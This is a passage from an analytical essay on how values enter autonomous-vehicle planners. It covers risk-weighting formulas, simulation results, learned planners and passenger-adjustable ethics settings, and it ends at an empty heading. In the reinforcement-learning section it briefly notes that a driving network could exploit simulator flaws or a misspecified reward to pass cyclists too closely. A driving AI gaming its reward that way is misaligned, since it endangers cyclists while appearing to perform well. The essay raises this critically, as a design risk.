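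A stricter limit did not always make the simulated traffic safer. The table shows Geisslinger's results for 2,000 scenarios. Total harm is the sum of the harm values in all simulated collisions.

| Maximum acceptable risk, per million | Average risk, per million | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 38.3 | 15.21 |
| 1,000 | 33.8 | 14.13 |
| 100 | 26.2 | 13.32 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 12.73 |

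Harm rose again at the strictest limit, probably because the other simulated vehicles followed fixed paths and drove into the AV if it slowed down or stopped. Real drivers would usually brake, so these results cannot show whether a limit of 1 per million would be better than 10 per million on a real road.

Geisslinger and colleagues think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility, and they do not recommend a number. They point out that governments already make similar decisions when they set speed limits.

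### The cost of risk

If a valid trajectory exists, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk cost has four parts. In the formulas below, n is the number of road users and R is the risk to each one.

- **Total risk:** J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
- **Equality:** J_E = the average difference between the risks of two road users, over all pairs
- **Worst-off:** J_M = (largest possible harm to anyone)^γ
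- **Responsibility:** J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ

The exponent γ makes the harm values smaller, so that they are comparable in size to the risks. The number r is 0 for someone who is not responsible for the danger and approaches 1 for someone who is almost entirely responsible. The complete risk cost is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

This is the version in Geisslinger's dissertation. The 2022 preprint prints the total-risk term twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel out. The preprint's text makes clear that the last term should be responsibility.

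Replacing that term would not fully correct the preprint, because its responsibility cost also lacks the division by n. Suppose there are three road users and one has an r of 0.5. Without the division, the total-risk and responsibility terms together give that person's risk a weight of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the car could lower its cost by putting that person in more danger. With the division, the weight is 1/6, half the weight on anyone else's risk.

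The first three parts give the following results for the cyclist case.

| Illustrative figures, invented case | Wait behind | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk, per million | 0.67 | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| Mean difference in risk between two people, per million | 0.67 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Largest harm in a crash | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

All three measures allow the car to wait, although passing wide scores just as well on equality. If the car has to pass, total risk and equality favour passing wide, but the worst-off principle favours passing close because it doesn't account for how unlikely a head-on crash is.

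Geisslinger ran an online survey with 247 volunteers to find weights for the three principles. Each answered nine questions about dividing risk between people, without knowing which person they would be. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. For 80.6 percent of participants, a single set of weights could explain all nine answers, compared with about 7 percent if people had answered at random. The sample was not representative, and Geisslinger notes that the average weights are a compromise between participants' views rather than a consensus.

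Even with these weights, how the car passes the cyclist depends on γ. With the illustrative figures, the car passes close if γ is below about 55 and wide if it is higher. Engineers may regard γ as a technical setting that puts harm and risk on the same scale, but here it also determines how much space the cyclist gets.

### Results from 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one that minimises only the AV's own risk and with a standard one that ignores risk. They used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection that Halder and colleagues also used to test ranked rules. The preprint gave all principles equal weight. Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also tested each principle alone, with no maximum acceptable risk.

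| Planner | Harm to AV occupants | Harm to vulnerable road users | Harm to people in other vehicles | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

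Geisslinger reports totals for all other road users and for vulnerable road users. The column for people in other vehicles is the first total minus the second.

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56 percent, but increased harm to the AV's occupants by about 6 percent and to people in other vehicles by about a third. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the AV, but people in other vehicles bore roughly two thirds of the added harm. Like the cyclists, they had not chosen to ride in an AV.

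The simplest planner, which minimised only total risk, caused less harm overall than the combination did. It also caused less harm to the AV's occupants and to people in other vehicles, and did slightly worse only for vulnerable road users, by 0.08. On these figures, there is little reason to add the equality and worst-off terms.

Used alone, the worst-off principle caused almost as much harm as the standard planner, and more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner. A planner that accounts only for how severe a crash could be may avoid a very unlikely severe crash by moving towards a likely one that is slightly less severe.

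The scenarios were much harder than normal traffic. Some were recorded on real roads, but researchers designed others to be dangerous. In a 2023 planning competition based on CommonRoad, the winning entries solved only 36 to 50 percent of the scenarios. The AV could also hit walls and road edges, while the other vehicles kept to fixed paths, which inflates the AV's share of the harm. The simulated car followed every plan exactly, and Geisslinger left out comfort costs.

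He also left out the responsibility term, because the AV always had to avoid the collision when nobody else could react. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data on collisions, so a difference as small as 0.3 in total harm may be due to chance.

### Can the principles be combined?

Critics have also argued in print that Geisslinger and colleagues, in designing the planner, took some principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios, according to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026).

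Geisslinger accepts in his dissertation that the principles conflict. He gives three examples in which one principle leads to option A and the other two lead to option B.

| Option A | Option B | Principle that chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0; the other is safe | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1; the other is safe | Equality |
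| One is certain to suffer harm 0.6 and the other harm 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst-off |

In the second example, the equality principle leads to the worst possible result for both people because that result is the same for both. Geisslinger thinks many people would prefer option B in all three cases. He treats the conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, so that when one leads to an unreasonable choice, the others can outweigh it.

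This is a good answer to the charge that the principles conflict, as long as the weights are suitable. Equal weights can produce a strange result in the cyclist case. While the car waits, the passenger and the cyclist each have a risk of 1 per million, and the oncoming driver has none. If the AV could give the driver a risk of 1 per million too, the mean risk would rise from 0.67 to 1, but the mean difference would fall from 0.67 to 0. The sum of the two would fall from 1.33 to 1, so the planner would rate the change as an improvement, even though it endangers the driver and benefits nobody. With these figures, this happens whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk, which is true of the equal weights in the preprint but not of the survey weights.

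The charge about context is harder to answer, especially for the worst-off principle. Geisslinger takes it from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what basic institutions people would choose for a society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls's worst-off are people whose prospects are poor over a lifetime, whereas the planner's are whoever might suffer the most harm in the next two seconds. When the AV passes wide, this could be the passenger or the oncoming driver, although cyclists are usually more vulnerable in traffic.

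Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing one's own position fits traffic better. But someone with an equal chance of being the passenger, the cyclist or the oncoming driver would have good reason to choose the lowest average risk, and the total-risk principle leads to the same choice.

The conflicts also occurred outside invented examples. In most of the 2,000 scenarios, the total-risk, equality and worst-off principles led to similar trajectories. In some, however, two principles led to trajectories that were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

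### Risk from each road user's perspective

Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the AV. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that other road users have different information. An AV that overtakes through a driver's blind spot may have plenty of room, but the driver does not know it is there and may be startled when it pulls in ahead.

They also say that the earlier planner ignores differences in how severe a collision is for each party. This seems mistaken, because the planner's harm model gives a cyclist a much larger change in velocity than the car that hits her. They are right that the planner ignores differences in what people know.

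For every other vehicle, their planner estimates two risks, one from the AV's perspective and one from that vehicle's. The second depends on how uncertain the other driver is about what the AV will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three versions of the planner:

- The egoistic version minimises the AV's risk.
- The altruistic version minimises the risk to others.
- The collective version minimises the average of these two costs.

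They tested these versions in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 recorded on a US highway. They ran the altruistic and collective versions with low, moderate and high uncertainty for the other drivers.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one increased the AV's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but the combined risk was no higher than with the egoistic version. The altruistic version did worst, because it put the AV at much greater risk and often left other road users not much safer than the collective version did.

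At one T-junction, the egoistic AV turned left ahead of an approaching car, while the other two versions let the car pass first. But the collective AV was not always slower. In one merging scenario, when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, it accelerated into a narrow gap because they could predict its path. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back.

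Tolksdorf and colleagues measured the same risk costs that their planner was designed to reduce, so the collective version's low combined cost is not surprising. The evidence is also limited because the other vehicles, as in the earlier simulations, did not react to the AV.

The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. They multiplied it by the same number for every driver in a scenario, but on a real road one driver may be watching the AV while another looks at a phone. They say models for estimating this uncertainty are still at an early stage.

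They also had a problem with the neural network that predicts where other road users will go. It often gave physically impossible predictions that were too confident about the first moments, and they replaced these with a simpler calculation. Geisslinger used the same network, so his risk estimates may have been unreliable too.

A cyclist usually can't see a car approaching from behind, so a collective planner should treat her as highly uncertain about it. The planner would probably leave her more room or wait longer to pass. This seems sensible because she might swerve around a pothole just as the car comes alongside. But if she rides straight, an unexpected pass may frighten her without making an injury more likely. Designers should count fear and injury separately, since a weight chosen for one may be wrong for the other.

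### How altruistic should the car be?

The egoistic, collective and altruistic versions resemble three settings of a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how much people care about others' results compared with their own. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues applied it to driving in 2019, using this formula:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward

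At an angle φ of 0 degrees, a driver is completely selfish. At 45 degrees, the driver gives equal weight to themselves and the other person, and at 90 degrees only the other person counts. Schwarting and colleagues estimated the angles of human drivers from their movements, which led to 25 percent smaller errors in predicting the drivers' behavior. This is good evidence that the angle helps describe human drivers, but it does not show which angle an AV should have.

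In the cyclist case, the AV's own cost is the risk to the passenger plus the weighted delay, and the cost to others is the risk to the cyclist and the oncoming driver. With the illustrative figures, the AV behaves as follows.

| Weight on each second of delay (illustrative) | Pass close | Pass wide | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 30° | 30° to 76° | Above 76° |
| 0.1 | Below 10° | Never | Above 10° |

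Even at an angle of 45 degrees, which sounds fair, the car passes wide with one weight and waits with the other. A company that announced only the angle would therefore leave out the weight, which also affects what the car does. A single angle also treats the cyclist and the oncoming driver as one "other person", so it cannot give the cyclist special protection.

Ethical Valence Theory, which Katherine Evans and colleagues published in 2020, gives each road user a claim on how the AV behaves. The strength of the claim, called its "valence", varies from person to person. A moral profile then determines how the AV responds to competing claims. One profile, risk-averse altruism, favours the person with the strongest claim unless this would put the passenger in severe danger. Another, threshold egoism, favours the passenger up to a set limit.

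If the cyclist has the strongest claim because she is the least protected, risk-averse altruism would make the car wait. If the car had to pass, the result would depend on what "severe danger" means, because passing wide could cause the passenger a severe harm (0.8), but the passenger's risk is only 3 per million. Designers would also have to choose the valences, which the German rules would not allow them to base on age or sex.

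Evans and colleagues present the theory as a way to compute different moral positions, without claiming to show which one is right. The theory is more flexible than a single angle, but it leaves designers with more to justify.

Geisslinger rejects both egoism and altruism as principles for his planner because each requires the software to know which road user is its passenger, while his idea of fairness requires choosing without that knowledge. This is a strong reason to give everyone's risk the same weight by default. A company that uses unequal weights should have to explain why, whether designers or passengers choose the setting.

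### People who break traffic rules

The responsibility term in Geisslinger's planner is an explicit departure from equal weights. It reduces the weight on a person's risk for any of three reasons:

- **Breaking a traffic rule:** The planner calculates the area that each road user could reach physically and legally. If a possible collision lies outside this area, the planner can treat that person as responsible for it.
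- **Bringing danger into traffic:** Drivers of motor vehicles always have a small share of responsibility, which depends on the vehicle's mass.
- **Being better able to avoid the crash:** In a rear-end collision, for example, the driver behind is responsible.

The first discount is defensible. Suppose a cyclist runs a red light. The AV can brake in its lane, with a risk of 0.30 to the cyclist, or swerve, with a risk of 0.25 to an oncoming driver who has done nothing wrong. A planner that minimises total risk would swerve. If it discounted the cyclist's risk by 20 percent, to 0.24, the AV would brake in its lane. This fits the German commission's protection of people who did not create the risk.

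Geisslinger and colleagues also hope that the discount would discourage pedestrians who know that AVs will stop from stepping in front of them. This argument is weaker because pedestrians would have to know about the discount and think about it before stepping out, and many who step out are children or have not noticed the car.

An AV also has very little information about why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. Geisslinger adds that a driver may seem responsible only because the AV can't detect the vehicle that the driver is trying to avoid. Even when the AV is right about who is responsible, the penalty can be out of proportion. A court might fine someone for riding without lights, whereas an AV that passes them more closely puts them at greater risk of injury.

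The discount could have this effect because the planner adds the risk cost to the cost of travel time. Suppose the cyclist is riding without lights and her risk counts for half. With a weight of 0.3 on each second of delay, the simple cost function from the first section gives these scores.

| Illustrative scores | Wait behind | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk counts in full | 8 | 13 | 8.6 |
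| Cyclist's risk counts for half | 7.5 | 7 | 7.6 |

The car squeezes past a cyclist who has no lights, although it would have waited behind her if she had them. She isn't endangering anyone else, and passing her only saves the passenger 20 seconds.

Geisslinger says the term is meant for trade-offs in which risk has to fall on one person or another. Designers could enforce this by applying the discount only when protecting the rule-breaker would endanger somebody else. The car would always weigh comfort and time against the full, undiscounted risk. The maximum acceptable risk is a further safeguard because it also applies to the undiscounted risk. With a limit of 10 per million, the car would have to wait rather than pass the unlit cyclist closely.

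A person who drives a heavy car has chosen to bring its weight into traffic, but a robotaxi passenger neither owns nor drives the car. If the planner discounts the passenger's risk because of the car's mass, it treats the passenger as responsible for a choice that the company made.

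## Values in driving systems trained on data

The planners described so far contain rules or weights that people wrote. A planner trained on data may contain neither. It is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and no single parameter determines how much a passenger's time counts. Its developers still make value choices when they select the driving it copies, define rewards, collect people's preferences or block some of its trajectories.

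### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, developers record how people drive and train a network to drive the same way. The network receives a recorded scene and outputs a trajectory. A training program then adjusts the network's parameters to bring the trajectory closer to what the human driver did, and repeats this millions of times.

Tesla relies heavily on this method. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said its engineers had found "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati reports two of his examples, driving around a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and claims that cars trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

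This is plausible for the puddle but less convincing for the cyclist, because the recordings show what drivers do and reflect her wishes only if the drivers respected them. Suppose 30 percent of the recorded drivers passed cyclists with less than 1.5 m of clearance. A network that copies them will pass that close about 30 percent of the time. It will also copy speeding and rolling through stop signs. A network that learns only the average can do something that no driver did. If half the drivers left 0.6 m and the other half 1.8 m, it will leave 1.2 m, which still breaks the 1.5 m rule.

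Developers can remove bad driving from the training recordings, as the draft British safety principles imply, but someone still has to decide whether to keep a recording of a driver who crossed a solid line to give a cyclist more room.

### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator by trial and error, and the training program makes actions that earn a high reward more likely. A reward resembles a cost function with the sign reversed. A planner calculates its cost function on the road, but the reward is usually needed only during training, so nobody can later inspect the car to look up how much weight the reward gave to delay.

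A badly specified reward can produce bad driving even when the training works perfectly. Suppose the reward deducts 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for the greatest harm, a death. A death then counts the same as 1,000 seconds of delay, which is less than 17 minutes. With the illustrative risks in the cyclist case, a car that maximizes this reward would pass close to the cyclist.

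The network can also exploit flaws in the simulator. If simulated cyclists always move aside when a car comes near, the network may learn that driving close to them clears the road.

### Preference labels

Developers can instead show people two trajectories and ask which is better. A second network learns to give each trajectory a score that predicts the answers, commonly with the formula

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

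The planner then trains with these scores as its reward. Chatbots are commonly trained this way, and Waymo's engineers have borrowed other ideas from language models. In the Waymo slides *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke describes trajectories as sentences in a new language.

The result depends on whose preferences the developers collect. In an illustrative survey about the cyclist, 70 percent of people who imagine themselves as the passenger prefer that the car pass close rather than wait, but only 10 percent of those who imagine themselves as the cyclist do. If 80 percent of participants take the passenger's view, passing close wins 58 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. If half of them do, it wins only 40 percent and the car learns to wait. Developers who show participants videos filmed from inside the car may get the first result unintentionally.

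### Filters on the output

A filter checks each trajectory that the network proposes and blocks any that break a limit. The limits reflect values, and so does what the car does when every proposal fails. If the filter requires 1.5 m of clearance around a cyclist, the car may stay behind the cyclist while the network keeps proposing a closer pass. A filter that blocks only predicted collisions would allow a pass with 0.8 m of clearance.

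Filters cannot correct how the network ranks the trajectories they allow. They also fail when they depend on the same faulty perception as the planner.

### What developers say about their systems

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that proposes trajectories, a Simulator where it practises, and a Critic that evaluates its driving. The Driver is trained by reinforcement learning, and a separate layer in the car verifies its trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer uses AI to check trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws. The Critic checks for unsafe or illegal driving, as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking.

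Neither account gives the limits set in the validation layer or how much weight comfort gets relative to safety in the Critic's evaluations. Outsiders have to guess even at the basic design. *Waymo AI*, Gravell's personal summary of the 2025 account, called the validator "presumably not learned", but Waymo later described it as AI-based.

It is also unclear how independent the checks are. The Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from one foundation model, a large network that Waymo adapts to each task. In the 2025 account, the same component generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If that model underestimates the danger of passing a cyclist closely, the Driver may pass too closely and the Critic may not flag it. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", and a Critic built from the same foundation model does not entirely remove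 this risk.

Waymo's values also seem to be coming less from the habits of human drivers and more from the company's own definition of "poor driving". The company used to train mainly on human driving, but it says its driverless miles now far exceed its manually driven ones. The Critic flags poor driving in the driverless miles, and the Driver trains on improved alternatives.

Other developers rely more on a single network that turns sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among them. Wayve sells its software to carmakers, and its chief executive, Alex Kendall, wants one large network that adapts quickly to each customer, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. When a carmaker buys such a network, the values in the training data carry over to its vehicles.

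Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour its own head start. Waymo published no figures comparing the two designs. Its claim to have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers covers the whole service, so it cannot show how much the validation layer contributes. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) links the first account to recent incidents in which Waymo's cars killed pets, which also gave the company a reason to reassure people.

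The outside evidence on Tesla is also limited. *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company is building maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking, years after Elon Musk called map-dependent driving brittle. Human drivers often exceed speed limits, so copying them may not have been enough here. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) relays one driver's account of a Tesla in supervised self-driving mode that failed to stop at an active railway crossing. A single account cannot show how often this happens, or whether the training data, the reward or perception caused the failure.

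### Driving rules inside a diffusion planner

Researchers have also tried to put explicit rules into the training itself. In September 2026, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, started from Diffusion Planner, a network trained on human driving that turns random noise into a trajectory through repeated small corrections. They trained it further to reduce

difference from human driving + 0.004 × sum of (weight × rule violation)

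The weights are 2.5 for avoiding collisions, 1.5 for progress, 0.8 each for lane keeping, speed limits and comfort, and 0.5 for physically feasible movement. During training, the program divides each violation by that rule's recent average, so a violation of the same size counts for more as the network improves and the average falls. An outsider would therefore need the averages as well as the weights to work out how much a violation counts.

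The collision rule requires a gap of

0.5 m + 0.8 s × closing speed + closing speed² / (2 × 4 m/s²)

An AV travelling at 36 km/h behind a cyclist at 15 km/h needs a gap of about 9.4 m. Once the car is alongside the cyclist, the closing speed should be zero and the required gap falls to 0.5 m, the same as for a truck. The 0.8 m pass would then satisfy the collision rule while keeping the car in its lane and on schedule. This set of rules therefore seems to favour the only manoeuvre that the 1.5 m clearance rule forbids.

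Ye and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a public driving dataset with a simulator, using simulated vehicles that react to the AV. The table shows the results for the hardest set of scenarios. Higher scores are better.

| Planner | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diffusion Planner | 68.94 | 86.95 | 92.65 | 85.29 |
| Further training without rules | 69.20 | 88.42 | 90.44 | 86.03 |
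| Further training with rules | 70.62 | 92.10 | 90.07 | 85.29 |
| Original, steered away from collisions while driving | 59.92 | 76.65 | 95.96 | 60.66 |

The second row makes this a fairly good experiment because it separates the effect of further training from that of the rules. Further training alone improved the collision score by 1.5 points, and the rules added another 3.7. Most of the lost progress also occurred without the rules, so the rules were not its main cause here. The last row shows that adding a rule only at the end can increase collisions, as happened when the original planner was steered away from them while driving.

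In the two other sets of scenarios, the rule-trained planner again had fewer collisions and made less progress than the original. Its overall score rose in one set and fell in the other, from 82.70 to 81.37. Whether fewer collisions with less progress counts as an improvement depends on how nuPlan weighs safety against progress. The results apparently come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

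The planner also reports a "pressure" for each rule, which estimates how strongly the rule would push the current trajectory to change. A small added network learned to predict these pressures, and its strongest pressure was for the same rule as in the exact calculation in 71 to 72 percent of moments. The correlation between its pressures and the matching risks over the next few seconds was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect. Engineers could use the pressures to find moments worth reviewing, but a high pressure does not prove that the rule caused the manoeuvre.

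### A driving model trained on the Highway Code

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, November 2026) reports a related experiment with a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces driving commands, in this case with a written reason. The researchers first trained the model to imitate an automated driver, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator.

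Reinforcement learning followed. For each scene, the software tried four actions, predicted where each would take the car, and checked three rules based on the Highway Code: safe speed, following distance and yielding to vulnerable road users. A rule scored +1 if the action satisfied it and −1 if not, and rules that did not apply were left out. The reward was

average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules satisfied − (difference from the demonstrated action)²

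On about 3,600 new images, the imitation-only model passed 92.9 percent of the rule checks, and the best version trained with rules passed 97.6 percent. Despite its high pass rate, the imitation-only model had a serious fault. It never slowed down when it had to yield to a pedestrian, while the best rule-trained version always did. Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6 to 100 percent, but compliance with the distance rule improved by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

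Dagda and colleagues attribute the failures on ice to demonstrations that did not always follow the rules. Systems trained by imitation typically copy the faults of their demonstrator, which in this case was a computer.

The public formula also lets readers find a flaw in the reward. A car gains less by yielding to a pedestrian when other rules also apply, such as keeping its distance from another vehicle. If yielding is the only rule that applies, a car that yields instead of driving on gains 2.05 points. If all three rules apply and it satisfies the other two either way, it gains only 0.68. If the demonstrator used 90 percent throttle, releasing the throttle completely loses the car 0.81 points, so when all three rules apply it earns more by driving on.

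The reward does not include comfort or trip completion. On straight roads, the best version braked in 38.7 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent for two other rule-trained versions, and it accelerated less. Dagda and colleagues argue that there was no trade-off between compliance and performance, because the commands also moved closer to the demonstrations, but they did not measure trip duration.

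The baseline was also weak, since the imitation-only model's throttle commands were off by 47 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for the best version. No version went through the second stage of training without any rules, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of more training. The tests used recorded scenes, and the model never drove a whole route. None of the three rules sets a clearance for overtaking a cyclist, so that distance would still depend mostly on the demonstrations.

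### Finding and changing the values

Regulators and other outsiders may want to know which values guide a car's driving and be able to have them changed. The three main designs differ a good deal in how easy they make this.

| | Fully learned | Learned, with a rule-based check | Explicitly specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the values are | Training data, rewards and preference labels | The same, plus the limits in the check | Rules, weights and limits |
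| What an outsider can find | How the car behaves in tests | Also the limits, if the company discloses them | The priorities, if the company discloses them |
| How to raise cyclist clearance from 1.5 m to 2 m | Change the data or reward, retrain and retest everything | Change one limit and test how the network copes | Change one number and retest |
| Typical failure | Copies a habit that nobody chose | Leaves the choice among allowed trajectories to the network | Follows a rule in a case that its authors did not foresee |

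Both experimental systems belong in the first column once they are driving. Their rules shape the training, but nothing enforces them on the road.

A regulator can still estimate a learned planner's values from its behaviour. It could simulate the cyclist many times with different expected delays and record the delay at which the car passes wide instead of waiting. If the car switches at 28 seconds, it accepts an added risk of 6 per million to save 26 seconds. With these illustrative figures, one unit of harm is equivalent to about 4.3 million seconds of delay, or 50 days. The estimate depends on the risk figures and applies only to the situations tested, and the next software update may change it.

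Changing a learned value is harder than measuring it, because one change can affect other behaviour. When Dagda and colleagues left out the yielding rule, yielding violations rose from 0 to 6.1 percent. Leaving out the speed rule instead raised them to 5.4 percent, and leaving out the distance rule raised them to 4.4 percent. An engineer who wanted only to relax the following distance would also have made the car less likely to yield.

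Explicit rules are easier to read and change than learned behavior, although even a car with a full rulebook usually depends on learned perception. A learned planner with a rule-based check seems a reasonable compromise if the company writes the most important limits as rules and publishes them. An AI-based check with undisclosed limits may make the car safer, but it doesn't help outsiders much in understanding the values behind its driving.

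### How much misalignment is acceptable

None of these designs will match everyone's values in every situation. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomous robots cannot be fully aligned with human values. They give four reasons: nobody clearly has the authority to choose values for everyone; a short list of values is vague, while a long one contains conflicts; values change over time; and software may not capture every exception to them.

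Van Lier and colleagues therefore ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the designers do, but the designers can limit the height and soften the ground. After taking such measures, they would accept the remaining risk only if it meets three conditions:

- **Limited:** There are credible limits on the harm, taking into account its likelihood, its severity, whether it is reversible, who is exposed and how small risks add up.
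- **Justified:** The people who accept the risk can defend it publicly, including who bears it and who can obtain protection or compensation.
- **Modifiable:** They can reassess the risk and change or stop the system when new problems appear.

Suppose a learned planner occasionally passes a cyclist with 1.4 m of clearance. The first condition requires a limit on such passes across the whole fleet. The second is harder to meet because the cyclist gains nothing from these passes. The third would require the company to detect close passes and correct them quickly, which is easier with a separate check than with retraining alone.

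Van Lier and colleagues also want people to have a rough idea of what a robot can and cannot do, as they do with animals. This is a good argument for firm limits on what a learned planner can do, even if nobody can predict its exact trajectory.

Van Lier and colleagues write mainly about robots that keep learning new skills after deployment, and they mention self-driving cars only in passing. Less is unknown about a robotaxi that does one job and changes only when the company installs a tested update. The idea of acceptability also does not settle who has the authority to decide. Van Lier and colleagues would ask a group of experts and stakeholders to judge the risk in each setting, but somebody has to choose the group, and cyclists could reasonably ask for a place in it.

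A company might also use "acceptable misalignment" to excuse faults it could fix. Van Lier and colleagues rule this out by requiring the company to first reduce the risk as far as reasonably possible. If a clearance limit would prevent most of the 1.4 m passes while adding a few seconds' delay, the company could not call those passes acceptable merely because the network learned them from human drivers.

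## What users should be allowed to adjust

A company that has built its values into a planner can still leave some choices to the people in the car, such as the cabin temperature, which affects nobody outside. But a control for speed or clearance changes the risk to a cyclist, who cannot reach it and probably doesn't know it exists.

### Four designs

A manufacturer has four main options:

- No control: the passenger enters a destination, and the company decides everything about the driving.
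- Comfort controls only: the passenger can also ask for gentler acceleration or slower cornering.
- Driving profiles within a safety limit: a driving profile is a selectable style, such as cautious or fast. It may change how much delay counts or how often the car changes lanes, but the limits on risk to other people are the same in every profile.
- An open ethics setting: an ethics setting changes how the vehicle weighs its passengers against other people, and "open" means that the user can move it as far as they like.

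Even comfort controls can affect safety. The car in the earlier example approaches a blind spot at 42 km/h, with 15 metres of visible road and planned braking of up to 6 m/s². If a passenger selects gentle braking and the software only lowers that figure to 3 m/s², the car needs about 26 metres to stop. To stop within the visible 15 metres, it would have to slow to 31 km/h before reaching the blind spot. A comfort control should therefore make the car slow down sooner and leave its emergency braking unchanged.

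### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), three legal scholars at the University of Bologna, make the fullest case for an open setting. In *The Ethical Knob*, they imagine a dial with three positions for unavoidable crashes. In the altruistic position, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In the impartial position, it counts everyone equally and chooses the fewest deaths. In the egoistic position, it always saves its passengers.

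Since a planner has only probabilities, they also describe a continuous dial. Its position *x*, from 0 to 1, is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight on another person's. Suppose the car can either swerve, which may kill the passenger, or drive on, which may kill a pedestrian. It swerves if

*x* × (probability that the passenger dies) < (1 − *x*) × (probability that the pedestrian dies)

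In their example, *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. Weighted by *x* and 1 − *x*, these risks are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the risk to the pedestrian falls to 70 percent, its weighted value falls to 0.28 and the car drives on, although an impartial car would still swerve. If *x* is 0.95, the passenger's life counts 19 times as much as the pedestrian's. The car would then drive on, even if that were certain to kill the pedestrian, whenever swerving had more than about a 5 percent chance of killing the passenger.

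One argument for the dial is autonomy. Contissa and colleagues cite Jason Millar's view that a car acts as its owner's moral proxy, so designers should leave such choices to the owner where they reasonably can. A dial would also let people change the setting from trip to trip, for example when a child is on board. People who would refuse a car with a compulsory impartial setting might accept one they can set themselves.

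The other main argument is about responsibility. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which excuses a person who harms somebody else to escape a present danger, if the harm is proportionate and there is no other way out. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life may be able to use this defence. A programmer probably can't, because they are in no danger when they write the code. Contissa and colleagues argue that the defence may apply again if the passenger makes the choice. The passenger could still owe compensation, and insurers would probably charge more for an egoistic setting. The manufacturer would be liable if the dial allowed an illegal choice, and legislators or courts would have to decide how selfish a setting could be.

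This legal argument has a gap, because choosing a setting in advance seems to weaken the necessity defence when the user is not in danger at the time of the choice. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes another excuse, the one for a driver who lets a car continue on its course instead of steering it into somebody.

The argument from autonomy also supports letting users adjust the setting in only one direction, toward protecting others. An adult travelling alone may reasonably choose to give up some of their own safety for other people, but it doesn't follow that they may give up some of a cyclist's safety for themselves.

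### The argument for a mandatory setting

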